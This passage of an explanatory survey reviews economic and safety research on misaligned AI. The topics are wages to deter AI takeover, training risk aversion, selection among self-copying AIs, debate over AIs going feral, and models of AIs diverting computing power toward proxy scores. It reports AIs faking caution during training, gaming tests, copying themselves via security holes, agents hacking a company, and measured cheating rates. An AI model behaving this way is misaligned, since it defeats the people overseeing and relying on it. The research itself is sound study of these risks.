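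The AI may also break its own promise. Once it has received a lump sum, it has no further reason to keep its word, and no court may be able to punish it. Regular wages work better because the AI would lose all its future pay by rebelling, which deters even a dishonest AI. But wages deter it only while its chance of taking over is lower than its chance of being paid. If it expects a 95 percent chance of payment and a 96 percent chance of a successful takeover, no wage is high enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their plan fails for extremely powerful AIs, but they hope that earlier, weaker AIs will help people align the more powerful ones.

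### Whether training can produce such preferences

Current AIs are not nearly risk-averse enough to trade a chance of takeover for a small share of resources. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up only about 5 percent of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes, and about 15 percent at stakes of $10 million. If the same 15 percent applied to an even chance of taking over, an AI would still want more than 40 percent of everything in exchange for giving up that chance. Ordinary safety training seems to help. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse.

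To make an AI much more risk-averse, developers would have to train it with small gambles, because they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic that this would work. A formula gives the right answer to each gamble, so developers can grade the AI's choices accurately, whereas it is often hard to tell whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction. Developers also don't have to get the AI's goals exactly right, since even a paperclip maximizer is safe to employ if it is risk-averse enough. However, an AI that already wants vast resources and understands its training could pretend to be cautious until it had a good opportunity to take them.

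Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes choices and then offered it hypothetical choices with astronomically high stakes. The best training methods raised the rate at which it chose the safe option, labeled "Cooperate", from about 2 percent to about 70 percent. Zhang and colleagues say this isn't consistent enough to rely on. If each choice were independent, an AI that cooperated 70 percent of the time would have only about a 3 percent chance of passing up ten opportunities to rebel in a row.

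Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character instead of on example gambles. The method worked much better on Google's Gemma models than on the Qwen models, though all of them could play the character when the description was in their instructions. On questions where the odds were close to the point of indifference, the larger Gemma model was too cautious every time.

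These experiments measure what models choose in imaginary situations, usually with the probabilities written out. A model that gives cautious answers might act differently if it found a real opportunity and had to estimate the odds itself. The experiments are better evidence that training can change a model's stated attitude to risk than that the change would carry over to real decisions.

Dhoot and colleagues also found that all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unwelcome side effect. A higher daily wage could make up for this. For an AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.5, a wage worth $394 today comes to about 75 cents a day, compared with about 11 cents at a factor of 0.9. But if the AI became too powerful for the contract to bind it, its impatience would be more dangerous, because the impatient AI in Thompson's games takes everything at once.

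## Market selection among AIs that copy themselves

The wages Thornley and MacAskill discuss would give an individual AI a reason to cooperate. But if AIs help to make more AIs, the population can become more harmful even when no AI changes its behavior, because the AIs that leave the most copies become more common. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether market prices would protect people from this. The danger in their model comes from small errors made when software is copied, and the AIs don't plan and needn't be intelligent.

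### An economy where machines make machines

A machine in this model is a unit of hardware with AI software on it. Machines use electricity to produce either consumer goods or more machines. Production uses up the existing machines, so the economy has to keep replacing them.

The machines' software differs only in *h*, the number of copies a machine makes of itself, software included, before it turns any remaining output into consumer goods. Firms buy machines at market prices, decide how much electricity to give them, and sell what they make. They can unplug a machine but can't change its software.

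Suppose a country has a fixed supply of electricity, and *H* machines sharing it produce 9*H*/(*H* + 1) units of output. Replacing each machine takes one unit, and people get whatever is left. Two machines produce 6 units, so people get 4, which is the most this economy can give them. Five machines produce 7.5 units, so people get 2.5. Eight machines produce 8 units, all of which go into replacing them, so people get nothing.

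With two machines, each produces 3 units. The best software therefore has *h* = 1, and makes one copy of itself and 2 units of consumer goods. Suppose a copying error creates a variant with *h* = 1.5. With the same electricity, it makes 1.5 copies of itself and only 1.5 units of consumer goods. Whether the variant spreads depends on what buyers know about it.

### When buyers can see the software

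Buyers who understand the software perfectly can pay different prices for different machines. In the example, a normal machine sells for 1, the same price as a unit of consumer goods, and the electricity to run it costs 2, so its owner spends 3 and earns 3. If buyers pay nothing for copies of the variant, anyone who runs one spends 2 on electricity and earns only 1.5 from the consumer goods. Firms therefore leave variants unplugged, and the variants disappear.

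Ely and Szentes prove that when software is visible, every competitive equilibrium gives people as much as the economy can provide. Some of these equilibria are also evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small number of variants can't multiply, but others are not. If buyers also paid 1 for a variant's copies, its owner would break even like everyone else and have no reason to unplug it, so the variant would multiply. The theorem shows that prices can contain variants when software is visible, but not that the market will reach those prices.

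### When buyers can't see the software

If nobody can tell machines apart, they all sell for the same price and get the same electricity. A variant that makes 1.5 copies of itself each generation is 3,300 times as common after 20 generations. Its owners aren't doing anything wrong, since they don't know they have it.

This economy has a second equilibrium, in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. In the example, each of the eight machines has just enough electricity to produce one unit, its own replacement. No variant can grow, because no machine can make more than one copy with so little electricity. Ely and Szentes prove that this is the only stable equilibrium when software is invisible.

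The proof shows which equilibria can withstand a few variants. It doesn't follow the economy from one equilibrium to the other or calculate how long the change would take. The final state is also strange, because machines and electricity both have a price of zero, so firms break even whether or not they run their machines. The model has no government, but one could turn off the power in this state without reducing anyone's income.

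### When buyers get a noisy signal

Ely and Szentes consider the most realistic case to be an intermediate one, in which people can't predict what a machine will do from its code but can measure its performance with some error. Before buying a machine, buyers see a signal equal to the number of copies its parent made plus a random error of at most *a* in either direction.

Since a normal machine makes exactly one copy, any signal between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a* looks normal. Buyers pay the same price for all machines with normal signals and give them the same electricity. The worst that can happen to a variant is that buyers scrap all its copies whenever the signal is too high. Even then, the average number of surviving copies is at least

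*h* × (the chance that its signal looks normal).

If this is more than 1, the variant spreads.

Suppose *a* = 0.1. If the errors have a triangular distribution, larger errors are less likely, and the likelihood falls steadily to zero at 0.1. If they have a uniform distribution, all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely. The table shows the lower limit on growth in each case.

| Copies made, *h* | Normal signal, triangular errors | Growth is at least | Normal signal, uniform errors | Growth is at least |
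|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99.5% | 1.005 | 95% | 0.960 |
| 1.02 | 98% | 0.9996 | 90% | 0.918 |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | 0.919 | 75% | 0.788 |

With triangular errors, the variant that makes 1.01 copies is certain to spread, because it makes 1 percent more copies than a normal machine and buyers can detect it only when the error is above 0.09, which happens 0.5 percent of the time. For very small deviations, halving the deviation halves the extra copies but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. So some variant is close enough to normal to spread, however accurate the signal is.

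With uniform errors, halving the deviation only halves the chance of detection, and the argument fails. In general, the growth limit rises as *h* goes slightly above 1 if the probability density of the error at its upper limit is below 1. That density is zero for triangular errors and 5 for uniform errors of up to 0.1. Ely and Szentes assume that the density is continuous, so it must fall to zero at the limits, which rules out uniform errors. Under this assumption, they prove that the only stable equilibrium is again the one where people consume nothing.

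A growth limit below 1 doesn't prove that people are safe, since buyers might not scrap every machine with an abnormal signal. But the uniform case shows that the claim "no matter how precise the signals" holds only for certain error distributions.

Precision also affects how fast a variant spreads. With triangular errors of up to 0.1, no variant is guaranteed to grow by more than about 0.5 percent per generation. At that rate, a variant would take about 1,900 generations to spread from one machine in a million to one in a hundred. If the errors are at most 0.01, guaranteed growth is at most 0.005 percent, and the same spread takes about 180,000 generations. Actual growth could be faster, and a generation of software might be short, but people would probably have time to try something other than adjusting prices.

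### Defenses other than prices

Suppose a regulator scrapped every machine with a signal above 1.08, knowing that some would be normal. With triangular errors of up to 0.1, this would destroy 2 percent of normal machines and 4.5 percent of the variants that make 1.01 copies. The variants would then decline by about 1.6 percent per generation relative to normal machines. Normal machines would have to make slightly more than one copy each to replace their losses.

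Firms have little reason to adopt this rule themselves. While variants are rare, nearly every machine with a signal of 1.09 is normal, so a firm that rejects one usually gives up a good machine. The benefit of keeping variants rare goes mostly to other people. The catastrophe is therefore partly an ordinary externality, which governments could address with standards or inspections.

The result also depends on exact copying, since a variant spreads because its copies inherit its error. If firms installed approved software on every new machine, a variant could make too many machines, but those machines would be normal. Even if firms reinstalled the software on only a random 1 percent of machines in each generation, a variant that makes 1.01 copies would leave at most 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 variants and would slowly die out. Variants that make many more copies could still spread, but firms would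 usually detect them from their signals.

Companies that run many copies of one approved model are already close to this arrangement. The assumption of inherited errors fits better if AIs train their own successors, and Ely and Szentes mention using AI to train AI as a current example of machines making machines. Salib's AI is reluctant to build a successor that might not share its goals, but the software in this model has no goals to protect, so it is never reluctant. It only has to pass on the tendency to make extra copies.

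### AIs that refuse to trade with selfish AIs

In Ely and Szentes's model, people still buy the machines and control the electricity. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) considers a future in which AIs make all the economic decisions and people only write the principles that the first AIs start with. Chassang asks whether those AIs could keep one another aligned.

In his farming game, AIs run farms that grow either barley or hops. Each barley farm meets a hops farm at random, and if both agree to trade, they can make beer. Each farm then gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. In every round some farms die, and the survivors win the vacant places in proportion to their investment. A new farm inherits the principles of the farm that won its place.

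Suppose most farms give half their beer to people. A selfish farm that gives nothing can invest twice as much, so it wins twice as many new farms. If all farms were replaced in each round, selfish farms would go from 1 percent of the population to a majority in seven rounds.

The other farms could refuse to trade with selfish ones, because Chassang assumes that each farm can read the other's principles before trading. But in a population of farms that share their beer and trade only with others that share, a farm that shares but trades with anyone does just as well, since there are no selfish farms to turn away and nobody penalizes it for being less strict. Such farms can become more common by chance, and selfish farms can then survive by trading with them.

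Adding a rule against trading with these indiscriminate farms doesn't solve the problem, because a farm can drop the new rule without penalty. Chassang proves that any finite chain of such rules has this weakness, because nobody enforces the last rule.

Farms can close this gap with a recursive rule. Each farm shares its beer and trades only with farms that are at least as strict as itself, which includes having this same rule. A farm that relaxes any of its principles loses all trade with the others. Chassang proves that a population of farms following this rule can resist any rare variant.

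But enforcers that give away half their beer grow faster than selfish farms only if selfish farms make up less than a third of the population. With 30 percent selfish farms, an enforcer finds a partner 70 percent of the time and invests half its beer, for an average of 0.35. A selfish farm finds a partner 30 percent of the time and invests all its beer, for an average of 0.30. With 40 percent selfish farms, the average is 0.30 for enforcers and 0.40 for selfish farms, so the enforcers decline.

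Groups of people can sustain costly sharing among themselves more easily than AIs can sustain giving to people. A group that punishes selfish members may do better than other groups because its members cooperate, so the habit of punishing can spread. But when AIs give beer to people, the AIs as a group don't benefit.

### Why repeated mutation defeats strict enforcers

A population of selfish farms is also stable, so it matters how easily mutations can shift a population from enforcers to selfish farms or back. Selfish farms can take over once they make up more than a third of the population, while enforcers need more than two thirds.

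With ten farms, a single selfish farm among nine enforcers eventually takes over with a probability of 2.6 percent. A single enforcer among nine selfish farms does so with a probability of 0.005 percent. If mutations are very rare and equally common in both directions, enforcers hold the whole population for a fraction of the long run equal to

(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / [1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)],

where *s* is the share of beer they give to people and *N* is the number of farms. With *s* = 0.5 and *N* = 10, this is about 0.2 percent.

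As the population grows, the fraction approaches zero, but the long run also takes longer to arrive. With 100 farms, a single selfish farm would take over a population of enforcers about once in 270 quadrillion attempts. Such a population could stay aligned for as long as anyone cared about, provided that mutations were rare and arrived one at a time.

### Enforcers that compromise when outnumbered

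Chassang proposes a pragmatic enforcer. Only when its own type is numerous enough does it share its beer with people and exclude other types from trade. When outnumbered, it behaves exactly like a selfish farm, trading with everyone and giving people nothing. It therefore does not shrink relative to selfish farms while it is a minority, and it can start excluding them again once it has a majority.

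He proves that, under suitable thresholds, pragmatic enforcers make up the whole population at least half the time as mutations become very rare. For example, suppose there are ten farms, and pragmatic enforcers start excluding others when they reach 50 percent of the population, start sharing at 85 percent, and share fully, giving away half their beer, at 95 percent. They then make up the whole population about 99 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the strict enforcers.

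This calculation assumes that farms regain the pragmatic rule as often as they lose it. Chassang concedes that equal rates are probably optimistic, since there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. If losing the rule were 100 times as likely as regaining it, the figure would drop to about 49 percent.

Another drawback of the rule is that people receive nothing while pragmatic enforcers are outnumbered. An observer who saw such an AI behaving selfishly couldn't tell from its behavior whether it would share again later. The scheme relies on the AIs being able to read one another's principles, and on those principles governing what they do. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes details of the principles behind its Claude models, but that it may be hard to check whether an AI applies them to every important decision.

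### A simulation with language models

Chassang also simulated the farming game with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna making the decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, and 40 farms were replaced each round. He did ten runs for each set of starting principles, which were short instructions in English, such as returning at least 50 percent of the beer to people.

Each farm's list of principles was also its only memory. Farms had to learn which colors of seed gave the best yields, and after every round the model revised the list to include what it had learned. The AIs may therefore have dropped principles about people simply to make room for what they had learned about seeds.

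| Starting principles | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Share, and trade only with sharers | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Recursive enforcement | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcement | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Recursive enforcement raised people's share of the beer, but the farms rejected so many trades that people received only slightly more beer than under the simpler rule. Pragmatic enforcement gave people both a larger share and more beer. Chassang found the same ranking with Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, where pragmatic enforcement gave people 34.4 percent.

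All four versions deteriorated. In the first three, the share fell gradually to about 6 percent by the last 20 rounds. Late in the runs, many farms' principles still mentioned people or included a rule for partial sharing, but the commitments became weaker or more conditional, or gave way to notes about growth and seeds.

The pragmatic AIs in the simulation were less ruthless than the ones in the theorem. They were told to give 50 percent when their trading partner was committed to sharing and 30 percent otherwise, and to relax their trading rules when the average farm gave less than 40 percent. The simulation therefore supports the general idea of adjusting strictness to conditions but doesn't test the theorem's specific rule.

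Chassang suggests that the theory of repeated mutation helps to explain why strict enforcement collapsed, but the rate of rewriting may explain more. In each round, every farm had a 25 percent chance that the model would overwrite one of its ten slots for principles, or a 2.5 percent chance for any particular principle. At that rate, half the farms would lose a given principle in about 27 rounds even if selfish farms had no advantage. Running the simulation without competition would show how much of the decline came from rewriting alone.

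AIs may also spread their aims without making complete copies of themselves. Chassang points to the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which agents passed on methods and goals through a shared message board.

### Selection on a trait that nobody priced

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a version without competition. Each population had 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

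Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents how the market paid them, and they had no memory and got no feedback.

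Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent in the market that penalized errors. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent and the average number of tokens roughly halved. The surviving prompts there included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

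Without competition, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, though with only ten runs this could have been chance. If anything, rewriting the prompts made agents more accurate, so selection caused the collapse.

Accuracy fell in the second market even though it never rewarded wrong answers. Agents that worked through the problem used more tokens, so those that used fewer were usually inaccurate. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, teachers neglect creative thinking because they respond to a bonus for test scores. The same distortion appeared here, although the agents didn't know there was an incentive to respond to.

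The experiment is good evidence that selection can change the behavior of language-model agents quickly. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because most customers would eventually stop paying for arithmetic that is wrong 90 percent of the time. The danger is greater where customers can't check the answers. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether selection would produce AIs that seek power, which is the concern of a broader argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

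### Does natural selection favor selfish AIs?

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AIs will evolve by natural selection and that this is bad for people. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain that he relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals in a population must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must inherit the differences. AIs plausibly meet all three, because there are many different models, people use some more than others, and developers build new models from successful old ones.

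Hendrycks adds that companies and governments will adopt whichever AIs help them beat their rivals. He expects these AIs to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. Animals sometimes evolve to help their relatives, or others who will return the favor, but he doubts that advanced AIs would have such reasons to help people. AIs can also copy themselves much faster than animals reproduce, so they could evolve much faster.

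Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. Developers similarly decide which AIs to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, and they see no reason to expect that it will by default produce selfish AIs, meaning ones that want to go on existing whatever their designers want.

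Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers can see when a plane crashes, and regulators know the main ways in which planes fail. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

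They think people can still direct the selection of AIs without understanding how the AIs work. For most of history, breeders knew nothing about genes and still produced useful animals and crops, though some varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. They don't claim that domestication makes AIs safe, since an army might breed AIs to be lethal, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

### Domestication when the breeder can't see the trait

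Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection could lead AIs to hide selfish traits from their developers only if each generation became slightly more selfish without developers responding effectively. They say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this. One possible reason comes from Ely and Szentes's model, in which buyers rarely detect a variant that makes 1.01 copies because it is so close to normal.

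The model doesn't refute the domestication argument, though, because its firms have unusually little control over reproduction. They decide how much electricity a machine gets, but the machine's software determines how many copies to make and what to install on them. A dog breeder in that position could starve a dog but couldn't choose its mate or keep its puppies from breeding. If firms could install the software themselves, they would have the kind of control Boudry and Friederich have in mind, and the catastrophe wouldn't follow.

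The two arguments also concern different traits. Ely and Szentes's variants make too many machines, but they don't want to survive and wouldn't resist being unplugged. Hendrycks's conclusion requires a further reason why AIs that deceive people or seek power would leave more copies. A deceptive AI might leave more copies if, for example, it got better reviews from customers, but it would leave fewer if customers and regulators could usually detect deception.

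### Could AIs escape domestication?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs would become dangerous if they went feral, meaning they reproduced and competed without human supervision. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this may happen soon. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers the arguments in their 2026 paper on evolvable AI.

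They object that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers instead select AIs for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better at chess than any person without becoming harder to control. That comparison is not very reassuring, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while companies are building AIs that use computers and spend money.

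They also argue that developers don't control the copying of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred dogs and crops without any central plan, and that this was still domestication. Differences in what users want should also lead to many kinds of AI instead of one selfish kind. That seems right as long as every copy needs a person who wants it. If some AIs could spread without anyone wanting them, greater variety would make it more likely that at least one did.

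Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, say that some AIs have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others by exploiting security holes. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They also warn that people can test complex AIs only by observing their behavior, which could miss rare but catastrophic failures. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep complete, centralized control over AI reproduction.

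Imperfect control could make matters worse once AIs have escaped. Müller and colleagues compare such control to antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts the comparison and thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects a long contest like that between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

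He also notes an exception, which is that human hunters wiped out several species of large, much less intelligent animals. Boudry thinks that feral AIs, unlike those hunters, would have to compete with well-behaved AIs that protect people. His optimism therefore depends on people having AIs that are loyal and about as capable as the feral ones.

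## Market prices as a check on diverted computing power

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices can keep an AI with a fixed objective working for its owner, leaving selection out of the analysis.

Each firm owns computing capacity *A*. Its AI uses an amount *b* for a task that nobody authorized and the remaining *a* = *A* − *b* for the firm's work. For example, a coding AI might use some of its computing power to get software to pass tests without making it do what customers need. The owner knows the AI's goal but can't control how it uses the capacity. After the AI divides the capacity, the firm hires workers to go with *a*.

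The AI chooses *b* to maximize

*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Here Π is the firm's profit, and *m* is the share the firm can expect to keep, given the chance of an economy-wide loss. The second term is the AI's proxy score from the unauthorized task. The AI gives that score weight ψ, and *b*₀ sets how quickly the gains from diverting more computing power diminish.

Let Π′(*a*) be the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity. Diverting that unit costs the AI *m* × Π′(*a*) and gains it ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*), so at its best choice

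*m* × Π′(*a*) = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*).

If the gain is smaller than the cost even at *b* = 0, the AI diverts nothing, so an AI can have a misaligned objective without acting on it. Unlike an AI whose objective leaves out profit, this AI never diverts all of its computing power, because firms in this model can't produce without AI and the last useful unit is extremely valuable.

### Two opposing forces

If all the AIs divert more computing power, firms have less AI doing useful work, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms hire them all. Cheaper labor raises the profit from the remaining AI work, which gives each AI a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline.

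Once wages have adjusted, the return to useful work is Π′(*a*) = γ*Ta*^(γ − 1), where *T* measures productivity and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful capacity rises by 1 percent. With γ = 0.2, halving useful capacity raises this return by 74 percent. Most of the increase occurs because useful capacity becomes scarcer within each firm. If a 1 percent rise in labor raises output by 0.4 percent, as in Pinter's main example, the return would rise by 59 percent even at a fixed wage. The rest comes from a 13 percent fall in wages.

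This restraint can strengthen as AI replaces workers. In another of Pinter's examples, the share of tasks that need people falls from 65 to 55 percent, and wages fall by 11 percent. Diversion also falls, from 11.4 to 6.6 percent of capacity, because useful AI work is now worth more. However, the example holds capacity fixed, and firms could undo the improvement if they responded by installing more AI.

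The second force works against price discipline. Let *X* be the average diversion across all firms. The probability of the common loss is

*q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*),

where ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. If the loss happens, people keep only a fraction ρ of output, so *m* = 1 − (1 − ρ)*q*. The AI's proxy score doesn't change. A coding AI gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. When other AIs divert more, useful work therefore becomes less rewarding relative to the proxy, and each AI diverts more itself. No single AI is large enough to affect *q*, so each ignores its own contribution.

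Pinter gives two reasons for assuming that diversion makes the common loss more likely. An AI's unauthorized actions can affect other firms, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Problems at one firm can also spread through shared systems. After a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they studied. These examples make some link plausible, but they don't show how large a loss to expect from diverting, say, a tenth of all AI capacity.

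### An economy with three equilibria

Pinter sets *A* = *T* = 1, γ = 0.2, *b*₀ = 0.1, ψ = 0.023, ξ = 5 and ρ = 0.01. The last number means that the common loss destroys 99 percent of output. All firms are alike, so *X* = *b*, and the AI's condition becomes

[0.01 + 0.99e^(−5*b*)] × 0.2 × (1 − *b*)^(−0.8) = 0.023/(0.1 + *b*).

If *b* = 0.03, the probability of the loss is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 0.139, so the firm expects to keep 0.862 of its profit. The return to useful work before any loss is 0.2 × 0.97^(−0.8), or 0.205. The left side of the equation is then 0.862 × 0.205 = 0.1767 and the right side is 0.023/0.13 = 0.1769, so 0.03 is a solution up to rounding.

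There are two more solutions, at about 0.35 and 0.87. The table compares all three, with output measured relative to an economy without diversion.

| Share of capacity diverted | Chance of the loss | Share of profit a firm expects to keep | Output before any loss | Expected output that people keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 14% | 86% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.35 | 83% | 18% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 0.87 | 99% | 2% | 0.66 | 0.01 |

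Market prices are a strong check on diversion in the third equilibrium, where useful work, before any loss, is worth about five times as much as in the first. But the AIs expect their firms to keep almost none of the profit, so they divert most of their capacity anyway.

Which equilibrium occurs depends on how much diversion the AIs expect from one another. If they keep revising their expectations to match the diversion those expectations would produce, expectations that start below 0.35 end up at 0.03, and those that start above 0.35 end up at 0.87. Pinter cautions that the model doesn't include an economic process that would produce these revisions.

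The low-diversion equilibrium can also disappear if ψ rises. As ψ goes from 0.023 to 0.0272, diversion in that equilibrium rises from 3 to about 15 percent. If ψ rises any further, the only remaining equilibrium has diversion of about 90 percent. Lowering ψ to 0.023 again might not bring diversion back down, because the AIs could keep expecting high diversion, and a high-diversion equilibrium exists until ψ falls below about 0.0167.

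Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium if

ξ(1 − ρ)(*A* + *b*₀) / [4(1 − γ)] < 1.

Risk has to be mild enough for scarcity to outweigh it. The left side is 1.70 in the example, and it would be below 1 if the loss destroyed less than 58 percent of output and nothing else changed. If the loss destroyed half of output, there would be only one equilibrium, in which the AIs would divert 1.9 percent of capacity. A smaller loss can produce several equilibria only if its probability rises faster with diversion than in the example.

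The second force also depends on the proxy score surviving the loss. If the loss cut the score in the same proportion as profit, *m* would no longer affect the AIs' choices, and they would divert 1.4 percent of capacity. That assumption seems reasonable for an AI that expects a disaster to end its own task as well. Even then, market discipline would arguably fall short, because people in the example would still face a 7 percent chance of losing nearly everything.

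### Why firms may install too much AI

So far the firms' capacity has been fixed. If owners choose capacity themselves, each expects its own AI to divert some of any new capacity, but takes wages and the chance of the common loss as given. Pinter proves that when AIs divert some capacity and the risk feedback isn't too strong, people would be better off if all firms together cut capacity slightly. The proof covers equilibria like the first and third in the table, but not the middle one.

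When all firms expand, the AIs divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected, partly because rising wages make useful AI work less profitable. The extra diversion also raises the chance of the common loss, which encourages the AIs to divert still more.

In Pinter's example, the loss destroys half of output, firms choose a capacity of 1, and the AIs divert 34 percent of it. Measured in units of welfare, the last bit of capacity costs 0.200 per unit but benefits society by only 0.141, so the best capacity for society is lower, at 0.86.

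By Pinter's formulas, the direct rise in the chance of a loss accounts for about 0.044 of the 0.059 gap, higher wages for 0.012, and the AIs' response to the higher risk for 0.003. So about three quarters of the gap is an ordinary externality, like pollution, and doesn't depend on how wages affect an AI's incentives. The wage part disappears if firms have to hire their workers before the AIs divide up the capacity.

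### How a second sector can reverse this

Suppose the final product combines software with devices, and firms in both sectors use AI. If device makers install more AI, they make more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software AIs then have a reason to move some of their existing capacity back to useful work.

In Pinter's example, AIs divert 61 percent of capacity in the first sector, which represents software, and 0.25 percent in the second. Each unit of capacity added to the second sector lowers total diversion by 0.021 units, while each unit added to the first raises it by 0.634. People gain from a small expansion of the second sector and lose from an expansion of the first.

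In this example, a small tax on AI capacity raises welfare if the first sector pays it and lowers welfare if the second sector does. Taxing both sectors raises welfare slightly. A tax equal to 10 percent of the average cost of installing another unit is worth as much to people as a 0.047 percent increase in consumption.

Pinter repeated the calculation with 27 combinations of the weights that the AIs put on their proxy scores. Expanding the second sector raised welfare in 25 of them, but it lowered total diversion in only 14. In the other 11 of those 25, the gain in production outweighed the added risk. A regulator who judged policies only by their effect on total diversion would therefore sometimes reject one that raises welfare.

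The reversal also depends on how easily buyers can replace software with devices. If a 1 percent rise in the relative price of software makes buyers cut their relative purchases of it by 3.5 percent or more, scarcity no longer raises its price enough to bring the software AIs back to work. In that case, as long as the risk feedback isn't too strong, adding capacity in either sector can't reduce total diversion.

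### Why more verification may not help

Owners could also pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make the proxy score harder to earn and so lower ψ. If only one firm does this, its AI does more useful work and wages don't change. If all firms do it, output and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable. The AIs then divert more computing power than each owner expected when buying the checks.

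Firms would therefore buy slightly more verification than is best for welfare if there were no common loss. When there is one, each firm's verification also protects the others, so firms may buy too little. Pinter doesn't establish which effect is larger in general. With the parameters from the paper's numerical example, the benefit from lower risk is about four times the harm from higher wages, so more verification would raise welfare.

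Moving money from capacity to verification is a safer recommendation. Pinter proves that if firms start from the mix that is best for them and all shift slightly toward verification, welfare rises, again provided that the feedback isn't too strong. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output doesn't fall. The AIs also divert less, and the common loss becomes less likely.

### What language models guess about the parameters

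To get a sense of realistic numbers, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, about an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. The questions were how much capacity AIs would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 percent, and how much income would survive such a loss.

With each response's central answers as inputs, the model has a single equilibrium in all 12 cases. The AIs divert between 1.0 and 6.6 percent of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. The left side of the uniqueness condition is at most 0.02, compared with 1.70 in the example with three equilibria.

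These numbers deserve very little weight. The language models' estimates were not based on measurements of diversion, and they used different definitions of it. Some covered only cheating on tests within a firm, while others covered actions that affect shared systems. Pinter also points out that the low diversion is largely an input. For example, one response put diversion without common risk at 2 percent, and the model's result was 2.011 percent. Two of the 36 scenarios from the language models imply a 68 and an 83 percent chance of a common loss. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values from within one response's ranges, though nobody knows how likely that combination is.

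### Measured cheating

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It reports the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high end, with a rate of 62.8 percent.

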